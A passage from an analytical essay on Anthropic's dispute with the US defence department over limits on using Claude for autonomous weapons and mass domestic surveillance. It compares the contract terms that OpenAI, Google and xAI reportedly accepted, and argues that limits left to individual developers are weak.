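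Anthropic's best reply is that refusing to sell something for one purpose is different from commanding an army. An engine maker that says its engine isn't safe in helicopters hasn't decided where the air force may fly, because the air force can buy another engine. Lin noted that Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department change supplier, and that Hegseth had boasted of having many others. The maker may also know things about its product that the buyer doesn't. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models fail.

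"All lawful uses" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because US law has no general ban on autonomous weapons and the department can itself rewrite the directive that contains the main rules on them. An elected government should set military policy, but that doesn't oblige every company to help with whatever the policy currently permits.

These arguments conflict less than the two sides' language suggests. Anthropic can refuse to sell a model without conditions, and even Lin accepted that the department may choose its own supplier. But the need for predictable weapons can't justify Hegseth's original order, which would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. Lin struck that order down. The D.C. Circuit upheld a narrower exclusion of Anthropic, from the department's own systems and from contractors' work for it.

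### One limit would expire and the other wouldn't

Anthropic has different reasons for its two limits. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but he objects to using Claude in them now because frontier models aren't reliable enough and the necessary guardrails don't yet exist. He offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, but it didn't accept.

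He objected on political principle to using AI for mass domestic surveillance, which he considers incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic also raised one technical worry, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But solving that problem would strengthen the main objection, because a perfectly accurate Claude would make mass surveillance more effective.

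Better alignment would therefore weaken the case for the weapons limit but not the case for the surveillance limit. If a future Claude could identify tanks in a crowded city as well as the best human crews, the first half of Amodei's case against autonomous weapons would no longer apply. His demand for guardrails would remain, but he treats it as one that people could meet.

This position is strange for anyone whose main fear is a ruler with obedient weapons, because for them the limit matters most once the weapons become reliable. Amodei seems to share some of that fear. In an essay published in January, according to the Northern District of California, he discussed the need for firm limits on both surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". He left that argument out of his case against the weapons in February, perhaps because a defence secretary is more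 likely to listen to a warning about reliability than to a warning that he might misuse the weapons himself.

### What the other laboratories accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It accepted "all lawful purposes", and published part of the contract to show that it had kept limits of its own. The published text bars the use of OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each target, so a weapon that satisfies the present directive could satisfy the contract without that approval. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so the department couldn't loosen the limit by rewriting the directive.

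OpenAI relies more on technical arrangements than Anthropic did. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and keeps some of its staff involved. Cloud-only access rules out one kind of autonomous weapon, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a data centre. It wouldn't stop a model at headquarters from choosing targets for drones that still have a link. In a leaked memo to his employees, Amodei called OpenAI's safety software "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer, but his doubt is reasonable, since outsiders can't check what the software would block.

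Other companies seem to have asked for less. According to press reports, xAI accepted all lawful uses for classified work. Google reportedly agreed to any lawful government purpose. Its contract reportedly says its models shouldn't be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto the government's decisions. The full contracts aren't public, so it is hard to say how much these differences would matter in practice.

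| Company | Uses it accepted | Limit on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All except two | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | None directed independently where existing rules require human control |
| Google, reportedly | Any lawful government purpose | Human oversight expected, with no veto |
| xAI, reportedly | All lawful uses | None known |

Anthropic's limit was the strictest, and the department responded by turning to the other developers. This is the basic weakness of leaving limits to developers. If four companies can each supply a good enough model and three refuse to let it control weapons, the army can use the fourth. A refusal can delay or embarrass a government, but it would seriously constrain one only if the developer's models were far ahead of everyone else's. Otherwise, only a rule that binds every supplier would work. The D.C. Circuit's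 reading of the law also makes voluntary limits riskier for every developer. If OpenAI's safety software blocked something the department wanted, the department could argue that OpenAI was manipulating its product too.
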